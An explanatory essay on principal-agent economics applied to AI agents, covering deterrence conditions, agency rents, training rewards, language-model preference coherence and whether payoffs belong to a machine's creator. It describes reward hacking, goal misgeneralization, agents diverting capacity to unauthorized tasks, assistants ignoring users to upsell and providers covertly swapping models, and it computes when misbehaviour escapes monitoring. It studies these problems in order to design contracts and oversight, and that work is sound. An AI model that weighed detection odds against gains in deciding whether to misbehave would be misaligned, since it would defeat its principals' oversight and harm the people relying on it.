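# Principal-agent models of autonomous AI: where the machine's payoff comes from

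## What does a principal-agent model assume about the agent?

In economics, a principal-agent model describes a situation in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and bears the result. Shareholders delegate to a chief executive, for example, and a car owner to a mechanic. The agent's interests differ from the principal's in some respect, and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Economists use these models to study how far pay, monitoring and the threat of dismissal can make up for these differences in interests and information. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, the manuscript of a standard textbook, trace the question back to Adam Smith's discussion of contracts in agriculture.

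Several recent papers treat an AI system as the agent, meaning a program that writes code, manages a mailbox or makes payments on someone's behalf. The economists who developed the theory had people in mind and could assume that a person wants wages. Modelers who put a machine in that role have to explain why it would want payment. One proposed reason is that whoever built or launched the system may collect what it gains. Another is that the system may need resources to keep running. What either reason must establish depends on what the standard model assumes about a human agent.

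### Hidden type and hidden action

A shop owner who wants to hire a manager cannot tell a capable candidate from one who merely interviews well. Economists call this problem hidden type, or adverse selection. The second name refers to the problem's effect. Bourlès (2023) explains in *Theory of incentives* that a party that cannot tell the types apart ends up dealing mostly with the worse ones. If the owner offers a wage suited to the average candidate, the good candidates find it too low and go elsewhere.

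Once the manager starts work, the owner cannot see whether the manager serves customers or sits in the back room, or whether all the cash reaches the till. This problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds both problems in the use of AI. A business may not know in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did the job well.

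A principal-agent problem requires both a conflict of interest and private information held by the agent. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) quotes Laffont and Martimort's point that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls him completely, even though the two want different things. For example, an owner who could watch the shop at no cost would pay only for the hours worked, and even a lazy manager would work them.

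Hidden type matters a good deal for AI, since a user may not know what a system is disposed to do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build their theory on it in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, where an AI agent's type consists of its preferences, available actions and information. But misbehaviour is an action, and the simplest account of what deters it comes from the moral-hazard model.

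### The deterrence condition

The model begins with a payoff function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number the agent tries to maximize. For an employee, the usual choice is pay minus the burden of working. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) write this as U = w − e, where w is the wage and e is effort.

Suppose the owner pays the manager 10 per period, and the job takes time and effort that he values at 6. (These figures are invented for illustration.) If he would get nothing elsewhere, he would take the job for 6. The remaining 4 is his agency rent, the amount an agent receives above the least it would accept for the task. Call this surplus s.

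He expects to receive it again next period, and the one after. A discount factor δ says how much a payoff one period away counts today. With δ = 0.9, a surplus of 4 next period counts as 3.6 now. The number can stand for impatience, or for the chance that the shop closes for reasons that have nothing to do with him. Adding up the whole stream gives the continuation value V, the present value to the agent of staying in the relationship:

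V = s + δs + δ²s + … = s/(1 − δ) = 4/0.1 = 40

Now let the manager have a chance to misbehave and gain an amount g on top of his usual surplus. The owner finds out with probability p. If she does, she dismisses him, and he gets nothing from then on, though he keeps g. If she does not, he carries on as before. His two options are worth:

Honest work: s + δV

One act of misbehaviour: s + g + (1 − p)δV

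The surplus s appears in both and drops out. Honest work is at least as good when

g ≤ pδV

The left side of this deterrence condition is what the agent gains by misbehaving once, and the right side is the future payoff he could lose, multiplied by the probability of losing it. With p = 0.5, the right side is 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 18. Idling for a period would save the manager only the 6 that work costs him, so he works. If a customer pays 40 in cash and leaves no record, honesty is worth 4 + 36 = 40 to him and pocketing the money is worth 4 + 40 + 18 = 62, so he pockets it. Better monitoring would not prevent this, because even certain detection deters only gains up to 36, the discounted value of keeping the job.

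Testing a single theft is enough, even though the manager could steal every period. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, derives the corresponding condition for workers in the same way, by checking one deviation. The shop shows why this works. If the manager steals every period until the owner catches him, his total payoff is M = s + g + (1 − p)δM. At g = 18, M is 22/0.55 = 40, which equals the value of honesty, so repeated theft becomes worthwhile at the same g as a single theft. At g = 40, M is 80, so a manager who faces that temptation every period will steal every period.

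The result depends on whether the agent keeps the money when caught. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), whose model Olken presents in *Corruption Lecture*, assumes that an official who takes a bribe b loses it if detected. A wage w then deters the bribe if it exceeds the outside wage v by b(1 − p)/p. If the shop owner likewise recovers the stolen cash whenever she detects the theft, the condition becomes (1 − p)g ≤ pδV, and the largest gain she can deter doubles from 18 to 36. Whether the money can be recovered matters for software that can move it beyond anyone's reach within seconds.

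### Why the agent earns a rent

The deterrence condition gives an owner who can fill the job for 6 a reason to pay 10. At a wage of 6 the surplus is zero, so V is zero, and the manager gives up nothing by risking dismissal. At a wage of 10 the manager earns a rent, which he would lose if dismissed.

She might prefer to threaten him with a fine, which costs her nothing as long as he behaves. If there is some chance of detection, a large enough fine would deter him however much he stood to gain from misbehaving, and she could cut the wage back to 6. Limited liability, a cap on what the principal can take from the agent as a penalty, prevents this. In the shop the cap is zero because the manager has no savings for her to seize, though he can still lose his job.

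Shapiro and Stiglitz mention performance bonds as a way round this. Workers put up a sum in advance and forfeit it if they shirk. Olken reports that Becker and Stigler proposed selling an official the job for a price equal to the rent, so that the official earns no more than the market wage overall. Olken also gives the objection that an employer who has already collected the fee has a motive to fire people without cause. Many workers could not afford the fee either. Akerlof and Katz find that without explicit bonds, in a variety of stylised cases, a firm does better to pay a wage premium than to tolerate shirking early in the contract.

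The rent has to be measured against what the agent could get elsewhere. For Shapiro and Stiglitz, a worker refrains from shirking when

q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e

Here q is the rate at which the firm detects shirking, V_E is the value of having a job, and V_U is the value of being unemployed. The effort saved, e, corresponds to g. If a fired worker could immediately get an identical job, V_E and V_U would be equal and, in their words, "everyone will shirk". The wage needed to prevent this is higher when unemployment is more comfortable. It is also higher when workers leave more often for other reasons, since someone who is about to leave has little to lose by being fired. The shop example omits these effects because it sets the value of the manager's outside prospects at zero. If he had an equally good job to go to, his effective V would be zero, however well the owner paid.

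### How well this describes people

There is decent evidence that people respond to the quantities on the right-hand side, though less sharply than the algebra suggests. In a field experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty. Missing spending on the main items fell from about 28 per cent to about 19 per cent, so a large share of the money still disappeared even when an audit was guaranteed. One likely reason is that the auditors mostly found breaches of procedure, which are weak grounds for punishment. The p in the model is the chance that the agent is penalised for misbehaving, which may be much lower than the audit rate.

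There is also evidence that the continuation value, V, affects how agents behave. Olken's lecture reports a study by Niehaus and Sukhtankar of corruption among officials in an Indian labour programme, which paid for some projects by the day and for others by the piece. When theft from one kind of project became more lucrative, theft from the other kind declined. The officials seem to have been protecting their position because it would let them steal later. This is consistent with the model, since V can consist of anything the agent would be sorry to lose. In a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, also in the lecture, higher pay for procurement officers had no detectable effect on prices until the analysis took account of how closely the city was auditing. This is roughly what one would expect if V affects behaviour only when multiplied by p.

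### What the terms presuppose

All of these studies concern people, and the model takes a good deal about people for granted. The surplus s is positive only because pay is good for the manager and work is a burden. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume the same of their workers, who "dislike putting forth effort, but enjoy consuming goods". The cash in the till counts as a gain g because the manager can spend it. V adds up later surpluses, so it also assumes that the manager who steals today is the same person who would have drawn next year's wages. The discount factor δ assumes that he cares about next year, though less than about today. The detection probability p comes closest to describing only the owner's monitoring, but it affects the manager's choice only because being caught leaves him worse off.

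If an agent's payoff function gives every outcome the same number, then s, V and g are all zero and the deterrence condition becomes 0 ≤ 0. The condition holds, but it doesn't predict whether the agent will be honest or steal, because both have the same payoff. Raising the wage or doubling the audits changes neither side. The inequality can be used to measure how strong an incentive is for an agent that already has something at stake, but not to establish that a given agent does.

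Papers on AI agents have kept the inequality and changed the names. In an application in *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), a principal reviews an AI agent's work in blocks of n tasks and restricts its access if any task sets off a warning. In one of the paper's two cases the rule supports honest behaviour when

g ≤ δⁿ[1 − (3/5)ⁿ]L

where L is what the restriction costs the agent. A longer block makes detection likelier and puts off the penalty. With δ = 0.9 and L set at 40 for comparison with the shop, the largest deterrable gain is 14.4 for a single task, rises to about 22.9 for a block of three and then declines. The calculation is useful to anyone designing a review schedule, provided L is greater than zero. The application simply posits that it is.

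*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) is more explicit, giving the agent a payoff much like an employee's, made up of a budget, a bonus, a cost of effort and a discounted continuation value. Su says this does not imply that AI agents have feelings or a subjective utility. Su treats the discount factor δ as a property of the software around the model, which depends on whether the agent keeps its memory and account from one task to the next. If the operator wipes the agent after each task, δ = 0. In the shop, that would reduce the right-hand side from 18 to 0, so even the smallest temptation would exceed it.

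Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study AI agents that sell services under an identity that carries a reputation. These agents can cheat, drop the damaged identity and come back under a new one, much like the instantly rehired worker in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model. They write that the payoff from cheating tempts "the agent or the entity controlling it". Their algebra is the same in either case, but whom a penalty would hurt depends on which of the two is tempted.

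Kolt calls self-interest the primary cause of agency problems among humans but finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue it. Bergemann and colleagues also ask where an AI system's preferences come from before using them. Suppose the shop owner replaces her manager with a program that orders stock, answers customers and handles payments, and the same untraceable 40 comes in. The program has no household to support and no evident fear of being switched off, so it is unclear what use it would have for the 10 per period or what it would lose if she dismissed it.

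## In what sense can a machine have a payoff?

An economist who models the shop owner's new program has to write down a payoff function for it, even though the owner knows of nothing the program wants. Bergemann and colleagues describe two readings of that function. On the literal reading, the payoff is the reward that the developer used to train the system. On the as-if reading, it summarizes how the system chooses. If the choices are coherent and stable, a modeler can represent them as if the system were maximizing some function, without claiming that anything inside it resembles a desire. Bergemann and colleagues compare the modeler to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how the human brain produces choices.

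### The reward used in training

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the developer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each situation. The program tries many actions, and the training algorithm adjusts it to take the highly rewarded ones more often. Suppose the shop's program received one point in training for each unit of recorded sales. On the literal reading, its payoff is recorded sales. It would then gain nothing by taking the untraceable 40 in cash, because money that never enters the ledger earns no points, but it would gain by making a false ledger entry, which earns points whether or not a customer paid. What counts as a gain g depends on the reward function, and it may look nothing like theft.

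A developer can also leave things that matter to people out of the reward function. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most humans dislike work, whereas a reward function can in principle give an AI agent no reason to shirk. If developers could specify exactly what they wanted, and the system pursued exactly that, there would be no conflict of interest to manage.

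*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function to a contract to explain why developers cannot fully specify the reward they intend. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers concluded decades ago that people can rarely write one. The parties do not think of every contingency, drafting terms for the rest is costly, and courts cannot verify some facts. Reward designers face similar limits. They overlook circumstances, they try to save on engineering, and no known technique can train a system to pursue some goals. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

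Incomplete contracts work tolerably well between people because other institutions fill the gaps. A worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she expects to lose money, reputation or peace of mind if she breaks it. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Wherever the stated reward differs from what people value, the machine can increase its reward while making people worse off. This is the conflict of interest that a principal-agent model needs, and it doesn't require the machine to be selfish.

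So far, the trained system has pursued the reward it received, and only the reward has been wrong. But a system may also learn to pursue something other than its reward, because training covers a limited set of situations and many different payoff functions agree on all of them. If every sale in the shop program's training was genuine, a program that pursues genuine sales would have earned the same points as one that pursues large numbers in the ledger. The two would behave differently only when they had a chance to make a false entry. Bergemann and colleagues mention this possibility, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization, as one reason a designer may be uncertain about an AI system's preferences.

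The literal reading is even harder to apply to a large language model, the kind of system behind most current AI agents. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of a text, then modifies it in several rounds with other objectives. Bergemann and colleagues write that the resulting preferences are often opaque and in most settings depend on the instructions the system has received. Hadfield and Koh accept that AI agents are optimizers but doubt that anyone can be sure what they optimize. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws. Although the training had concerned only code, the model then advised a user who had trouble with a spouse to hire an assassin.

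### Payoff as a summary of choices

The as-if reading is based only on what the system chooses, regardless of its training history. Economists call this approach revealed preference, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938.

Suppose the shop's program has a spare hour each night, in which it can reorder stock (R), answer email (E) or do the accounts (A). The owner offers it two of these at a time. It picks R over E, E over A, and R over A. Three numbers in the right order describe these choices, for instance U(R) = 3, U(E) = 2 and U(A) = 1, and the program behaves as if it were maximizing U. Now change one answer, so that it picks A over R. The numbers would have to satisfy

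U(R) > U(E) > U(A) > U(R)

which is impossible, because no number is larger than itself. Economists call the missing property transitivity: if a chooser prefers R to E and E to A, it must also prefer R to A. For a finite list of options, a payoff function exists if the choices are transitive and the chooser can compare every pair, with ties allowed.

A program with circular preferences is also easy to exploit. If it would pay a small fee to switch from task A to task E, another to switch from E to R, and a third to switch from R back to A, a supplier could collect all three fees and leave it with the task it started with.

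The deterrence condition weighs a gain against an uncertain loss, so the distances between the numbers matter as well as their order. The values 300, 2 and 1 describe the program's transitive choices just as well as 3, 2 and 1, but they can lead to different choices when the owner offers it either email for certain or a coin toss between R and A. With 3, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 2 on average, the same as email. With 300, 2 and 1, it is worth 150.5, so the program takes the gamble. Choices between gambles can therefore fix the distances, provided the program has the expected utility property, which means that it values a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes.

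### Do language models choose coherently?

The case for coherence rests largely on Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Then they had 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of them, answering only A or B. They put each pair in both orders and pooled the answers into a probability. To these probabilities they fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

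P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50 per cent when two outcomes have the same average utility, and about 84 per cent when their averages differ by the square root in the denominator.

In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. Larger models also came closer to satisfying the expected utility property. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

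A developer is unlikely to have intended some of these preferences. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the monthly discount shrinks as the delay grows, and a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. Even on this favorable evidence, the formula V = s/(1 − δ), which assumes a constant rate, would be an approximation for such a model.

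Later tests suggest that pooling the answers may account for some of the coherence. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking if the model had to follow it at least half the time for each pair. Only 8 sets did if the model had to follow it nine times out of ten. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have one consistent ranking, and it matched none of the individual sets.

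Pooling is reasonable because a chooser who is indifferent but has to answer may always pick the first option, and averaging over both orders correctly records a tie. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. Given two identical portfolios, most of the models strongly favored one position on the menu. After Buchanan and Foster corrected for position, the models' transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1.000, and no model preferred a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk, though portfolios described by two numbers are probably easier to rank than moral wrongs.

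The strength of these preferences was less stable than their order. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one already on the menu, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other shifted in every model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with numerical judgments, such as how much a given person would pay for a flight or a hotel room. No single utility function could reproduce the answers of the six models tested. Those answers concern a user's preferences, not the model's own, but they are another reason to be cautious about the size of the differences between payoffs, on which the deterrence condition depends.

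### One payoff function or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose instead that a model may switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. The idea comes from voting theory. Suppose a system follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of two thirds, so its overall preferences are circular even though each ranking is consistent.

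They tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Their statistical test rejected a single ranking with uniform noise in nearly all cases, even after they controlled for wording and order. The version used by Mazeika and colleagues lets some outcomes be noisier than others, so it could fit some of the patterns that this test rejects, but not a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

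A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking. For the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1 for one of Google's Gemma models to nearly 5 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was also about four for the half-lives, where there is a right answer, so the extra rankings do not always represent different values.

With a mixture, the principal would have no single V that she could threaten to take away. Suppose an agent values its continued employment at 40 half of the time and at 0 the rest of the time. If p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the principal can deter gains of up to 18 when the value is 40 and none when it is 0. Using the average value of 20 would wrongly imply that she can always deter gains of up to 9.

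### Whether preferences work as incentives

An agent could have coherent preferences and still not work harder for the things it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models. They fitted a utility ranking for each model, and the rankings predicted choices not used in the fitting with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, framed as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

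Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the essays written for the high-ranked one in 51.2 per cent of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility did not change this, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The quality of the essays did vary with the prompt, since those written with a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against those written from the same prompt without it.

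This result casts doubt on the idea that promising a machine something it ranks highly will make it work harder. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour, which is a choice between two actions and so more like the questions that Mazeika and colleagues asked. Zhou and Ackerman cite other work in which models' preferences did predict the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. In Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment, the outcomes on offer were lives saved and policies adopted, not payments to the model or threats to shut it down. They also did not test the most advanced models.

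### The objection from free will

In *Rethinking Agency Theory*, Vaezi (2026) objects to applying agency theory to machines at all, arguing that it presupposes free will and the capacity for responsibility. Vaezi holds that a program can't decide or answer for its actions the way a manager who empties the till can. Calling the program an agent in the same sense is therefore, in Vaezi's view, a category error that risks confusion about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

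One reply is that a machine could have free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that a system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions through those goals and beliefs. A system shows evidence of these capacities if we need them to explain its behavior well, and economists and political scientists treat people the same way. List leaves open whether any current system qualifies. Critics often require more for free will, so the disagreement is partly about what the term means.

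A simpler reply is that the principal-agent model does not use the notion of blame. Its deterrence condition requires only that the agent misbehave less when the penalty for misbehaviour is larger. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses the theory in this limited sense. Economists also apply it to firms without settling whether a firm has a will of its own.

A machine can have a payoff function under both readings, but neither determines what that function contains. A modeler who wants the program to gain from the untraceable 40 still has to give a reason, either that the money goes to its creator or that the program needs resources to keep running.

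## What follows if the payoff belongs to the machine's creator?

The shop owner's program has no use for an untraceable 40, but the developer who rents it to her does. He is the program's creator, the person or firm that built or launched it and may receive what it gains. Suppose he wrote it so that any cash it diverts goes to his own account. The program only carries out his instructions, and he spends the money. An economist can avoid adding him to the model as a third person by giving the program his payoff function. In the model, the program then gains 40 when he gains 40, and loses whatever he would lose if the owner found out.

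Economists seldom spell this justification out. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) come closest in *Teaming Up with AI*. They want to use contracts to get good work out of AI agents, and contracts work only on parties that care about payment, so they assume that an agent maximizes the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task. They write that this assumption is "based to some extent on conflating AI agents with their providers". Most providers are companies that seek profit, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect the agents to weigh payment against cost as the companies do, either because the company designed them to or because they absorbed its goals in training.

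An agent can economize by design without having goals of its own. An agent that had absorbed the company's goals would look for profit even in situations that nobody at the company had thought about, and showing that would take separate evidence. The evidence offered concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which became worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes that let the model decide how long to think and set the default effort to the middle of the range. The episode shows how a provider's concern about costs can reach an agent through its settings, but not that the model cared about costs. Whether the company gained depends on how the customer pays. A subscriber who uses fewer tokens, the units in which providers measure text, is cheaper to serve, but a customer who pays by the token also pays less.

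In Su's model, a bonus is a claim on future computing, "not a cash transfer to a third party". If the payoff belonged to the machine's creator, the bonus would be such a transfer.

### Providers who cut corners

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) holds that human agents have desires of their own, whereas AI systems are misaligned only because they lack information. That account leaves out the designer's interests. A company may know exactly what its customers want and still sell them something cheaper.

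Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen study such a case in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024). A clinic pays a company by the token to summarize medical notes with the company's most advanced model. The company can send some of the notes to a cheaper model and keep the difference. If a summary is poor, the clinic will probably blame the randomness of language models. In the formal model, the company is the agent, and the language models are just the actions it can choose from.

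Their remedy is to pay for results. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated test passes or fails each job. The advanced model costs the company 3 per job and passes 80 per cent of the time, while the cheap one costs 1 and passes 40 per cent of the time. If the customer pays t for a pass and nothing for a fail, the company does at least as well with the advanced model when

0.8t − 3 ≥ 0.4t − 1

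which means that t must be at least 5. At that price the company receives 4 per job on average and keeps 1 after costs. This is an agency rent, and it has the same source as the shop manager's. Limited liability lets the customer withhold payment for bad work but not charge the company for it.

The price depends heavily on how much the two models' results differ. If the cheap model passed 70 per cent of the time, t would have to be 20, and the customer would pay an average of 16 per job for work that costs 3. She might do better to buy the cheap model openly. Saig and colleagues found the same effect when they computed contracts from the published test scores of three CodeLlama models. The easier of two sets of programming problems required the higher payment because the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower there.

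When scores can take many values, a good contract resembles a statistical test of which model wrote the text. It pays for scores that the advanced model often gets and the cheap one rarely does. Saig and colleagues prove that the lowest possible top payment is

b / (1 − E)

where b is the most that the company could save by switching models and E is the sum of two error rates: how often the cheap model's work earns the payment and how often the advanced model's work misses it. In the example, E is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and b is 2, which again gives 5. The customer needs only an upper limit on the saving, not the company's actual costs. Working from such a limit raised the payment by about 15 per cent on both sets of programming problems.

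Paying for results matters more if customers cannot detect the substitution directly. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) reports that auditors find it hard to detect from the responses alone, and that some researchers have proposed verification through special hardware. Good evaluation is also expensive, so the paper's contracts require it only when a cheaper check gives reason for it. In an experiment that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, the customer first checks the length of the answer. The customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. A stronger model judges the short answers, and the customer pays $0.47 for those it favors. The customer did 14 per cent better than under the best simpler contract.

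These figures come from test data and the assumption that a provider maximizes profit, so they don't show how a real provider would respond. A customer may also lack the bargaining power to set such terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that only large customers will be able to negotiate such terms if a few providers dominate the market. However, Amazon already recommends payment by outcome in its 2026 guidance, for example a set amount for each successful hire when an AI system does the recruiting.

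Yoo and Giannetti (2024), in *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI*, treat the developer as the agent and the user as the principal. The hidden action is the developer's effort to make the AI system behave ethically, and the system has no payoff. Suppose that careful work brings the user an average benefit of 100 and costs the developer 20, while careless work brings 70 and costs 5. The developer could earn 10 elsewhere. Under Yoo and Giannetti's contract, the developer receives the whole benefit and pays the user a fixed sum, here 70. Careful work then leaves the developer 100 − 70 − 20 = 10, and careless work leaves 70 − 70 − 5 = −5. The user gets 70 either way and doesn't need to observe the effort.

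This is the same arrangement as selling an official the job, and it has a similar weakness. The developer owes 70 even if the benefit in a bad year is only 20, so the contract suits only developers who are rich enough to pay and indifferent to risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the equivalent of selling the firm to a robot is giving the robot the true human utility function. Somebody would have to know that function and write it down for the robot, whereas a developer needs only a share of the proceeds.

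A model that treats the developer as the agent also covers failures in which the machine is not disloyal. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence, as when a customer service program gives wrong information about a company's policies. Paying the developer for accurate answers might help, even though paying the program more would not.

### Choosing a machine to compete with

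A creator can also gain by giving the machine a payoff function that differs from his own. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who enter their costs or valuations into a learning program and let it compete for them. In one example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms enter their true costs, each program settles on an output of 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36.

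Now one firm tells its program that a unit costs only 3/8. The program produces more, the rival's program learns to produce less, and the firm's true profit rises to 1/32. The rival has the same incentive to understate its costs. When both firms do so, they report costs of 2/5, produce too much and earn only 1/50 each. A modeler who treated the programs' payoffs as the owners' profits would overestimate those profits, because the programs use false costs. The modeler can explain the programs' payoff functions only as choices the owners made.

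In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) build their games around that choice. The players are the people who deploy agents, and a move is the choice of a model, a prompt or a tool. In their main example, two parties send agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Whatever the other side does, the first party earns most with the cheap model, and the second earns most with the cheap model and the tool. Each then earns 3.90. If both used strong models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23.

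No agent in this game misbehaves, so punishing one would not improve the result. A platform that hosts the negotiation could improve it by banning the tool. The parties would still choose cheap models, but their combined payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party's payoff would fall by 0.05.

### What shutdown and fines cost the creator

The shop owner can threaten to shut the program down, but a shutdown would hurt the developer much less than dismissal would hurt a manager. With the earlier figures, where 6 is now the developer's cost of running the program, V is again 40 and p is 0.5. A dismissed manager would lose δV = 36, but the developer can put the same program back on the market under another name. If that costs him 5 and he finds an equally good client at once, he loses only 5.

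Let R be the cost of relaunching and F a fine that he must pay if she detects the theft, with both due immediately. The developer has no reason to let the program steal when

g ≤ p[min(δV, R) + F]

The minimum appears because the creator can give up the business when a relaunch would cost more than it is worth. Without a fine, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, compared with 18 for the manager. Higher pay would help only if his next client paid less. If every shop raised its fee, V would rise, but he would still lose only 5.

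To deter a gain of 40, the fine must satisfy

40 ≤ 0.5(5 + F)

so F must be at least 75. A developer with only 30 that a court could seize will not be deterred by the threat of 75, since he can't pay it. The most he can expect to lose is 0.5 × 35 = 17.5, and even certain detection would cost him only 35. If the owner could recover the stolen 40 whenever she detected the theft, she would have a better chance. He would then keep the money only when she missed it, and a detection rate of just over 53 per cent would be enough, provided he could still find the 5 for a relaunch.

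*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can meaningfully fine an AI agent. If the payoff belongs to the machine's creator, nobody needs to, because the fine falls on a person or a firm. The discount factor, δ, is also the developer's. In Su's account, wiping the program's memory after each task reduces δ to zero, but here it makes no difference because the developer still remembers. However, the penalty can affect the program only through the developer. If the developer has already released the program and can't update it, a new fine will not change what it does.

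A relaunch may cost more than the price of a new name because, as Gatta and colleagues point out, a seller who starts again has to rebuild demand, even where creating an identity is cheap. If the developer had no client for three periods after a shutdown, he would lose another 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92, or about 9.8, and the necessary fine would fall to about 65. They also find that a good reputation gives the seller more future business to lose but also more to steal, because clients entrust more money to a seller with a good record. Under some conditions, the temptation to steal therefore grows with the reputation.

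One proposed remedy is a deposit that the seller forfeits after misbehaving. This works even when nobody knows who the seller is, because someone else already holds the money. It doesn't work on a developer who has 30 and would need to deposit 75. Tying up the money also makes honest business less profitable, which is a cost in the proposal's model.

Large providers have more to lose. Suppose the developer serves 1,000 shops, each worth 36 to him in future income, and news of one theft would drive ten of them away for good. He would lose 360, so with p = 0.5 the expected loss of 180 far exceeds the 40 he could gain. But if the program robbed all 1,000 shops on the same night, he would collect 40,000, more than the 36,000 his business is worth. Reputation protects shops well against an occasional theft by an established firm, but much less against theft by a firm that is about to close.

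### When the gain goes elsewhere

All of this assumes that the machine does what its creator would want. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how closely language models follow a payoff that someone assigns to them. In a text game, a model could either keep a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee k to uncover a hazard that threatened another player. If it paid, the team earned 1, and the model received a share α of that. Paying therefore raised its own payoff only when

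α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, for example, its share had to exceed 45 per cent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched at almost exactly the predicted share across nine fees, with an average error of 0.013. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the decisions in which paying lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to the other player's safety. The payoffs were points in a game, and the departures from self-interest helped someone else. Still, neither a developer who built a program on such a model nor an economist could assume that it would pursue whatever payoff the developer gave it.

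A machine may also pursue something worthless to its owner. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm whose AI agent diverts part of its capacity to an unauthorized task because this raises a proxy score, which earns the owner nothing. The owner knows how the agent will respond but can control only how much capacity he delegates, not how the agent uses it. A fine would punish an owner who already loses from the diversion and could respond only by delegating less. The owner's payoff can't explain the agent's behavior, because the agent's goal conflicts with it.

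In other cases the gain goes to an outsider. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) is about personal assistants that recommend more expensive products to users who seem wealthy, even when the user asks them not to. The paper defines the problem by the prices alone, without assuming intentions or a utility function. The higher price goes to a seller, who may have had no part in building the assistant. The developer might gain nothing, so this is not necessarily misbehaviour for profit.

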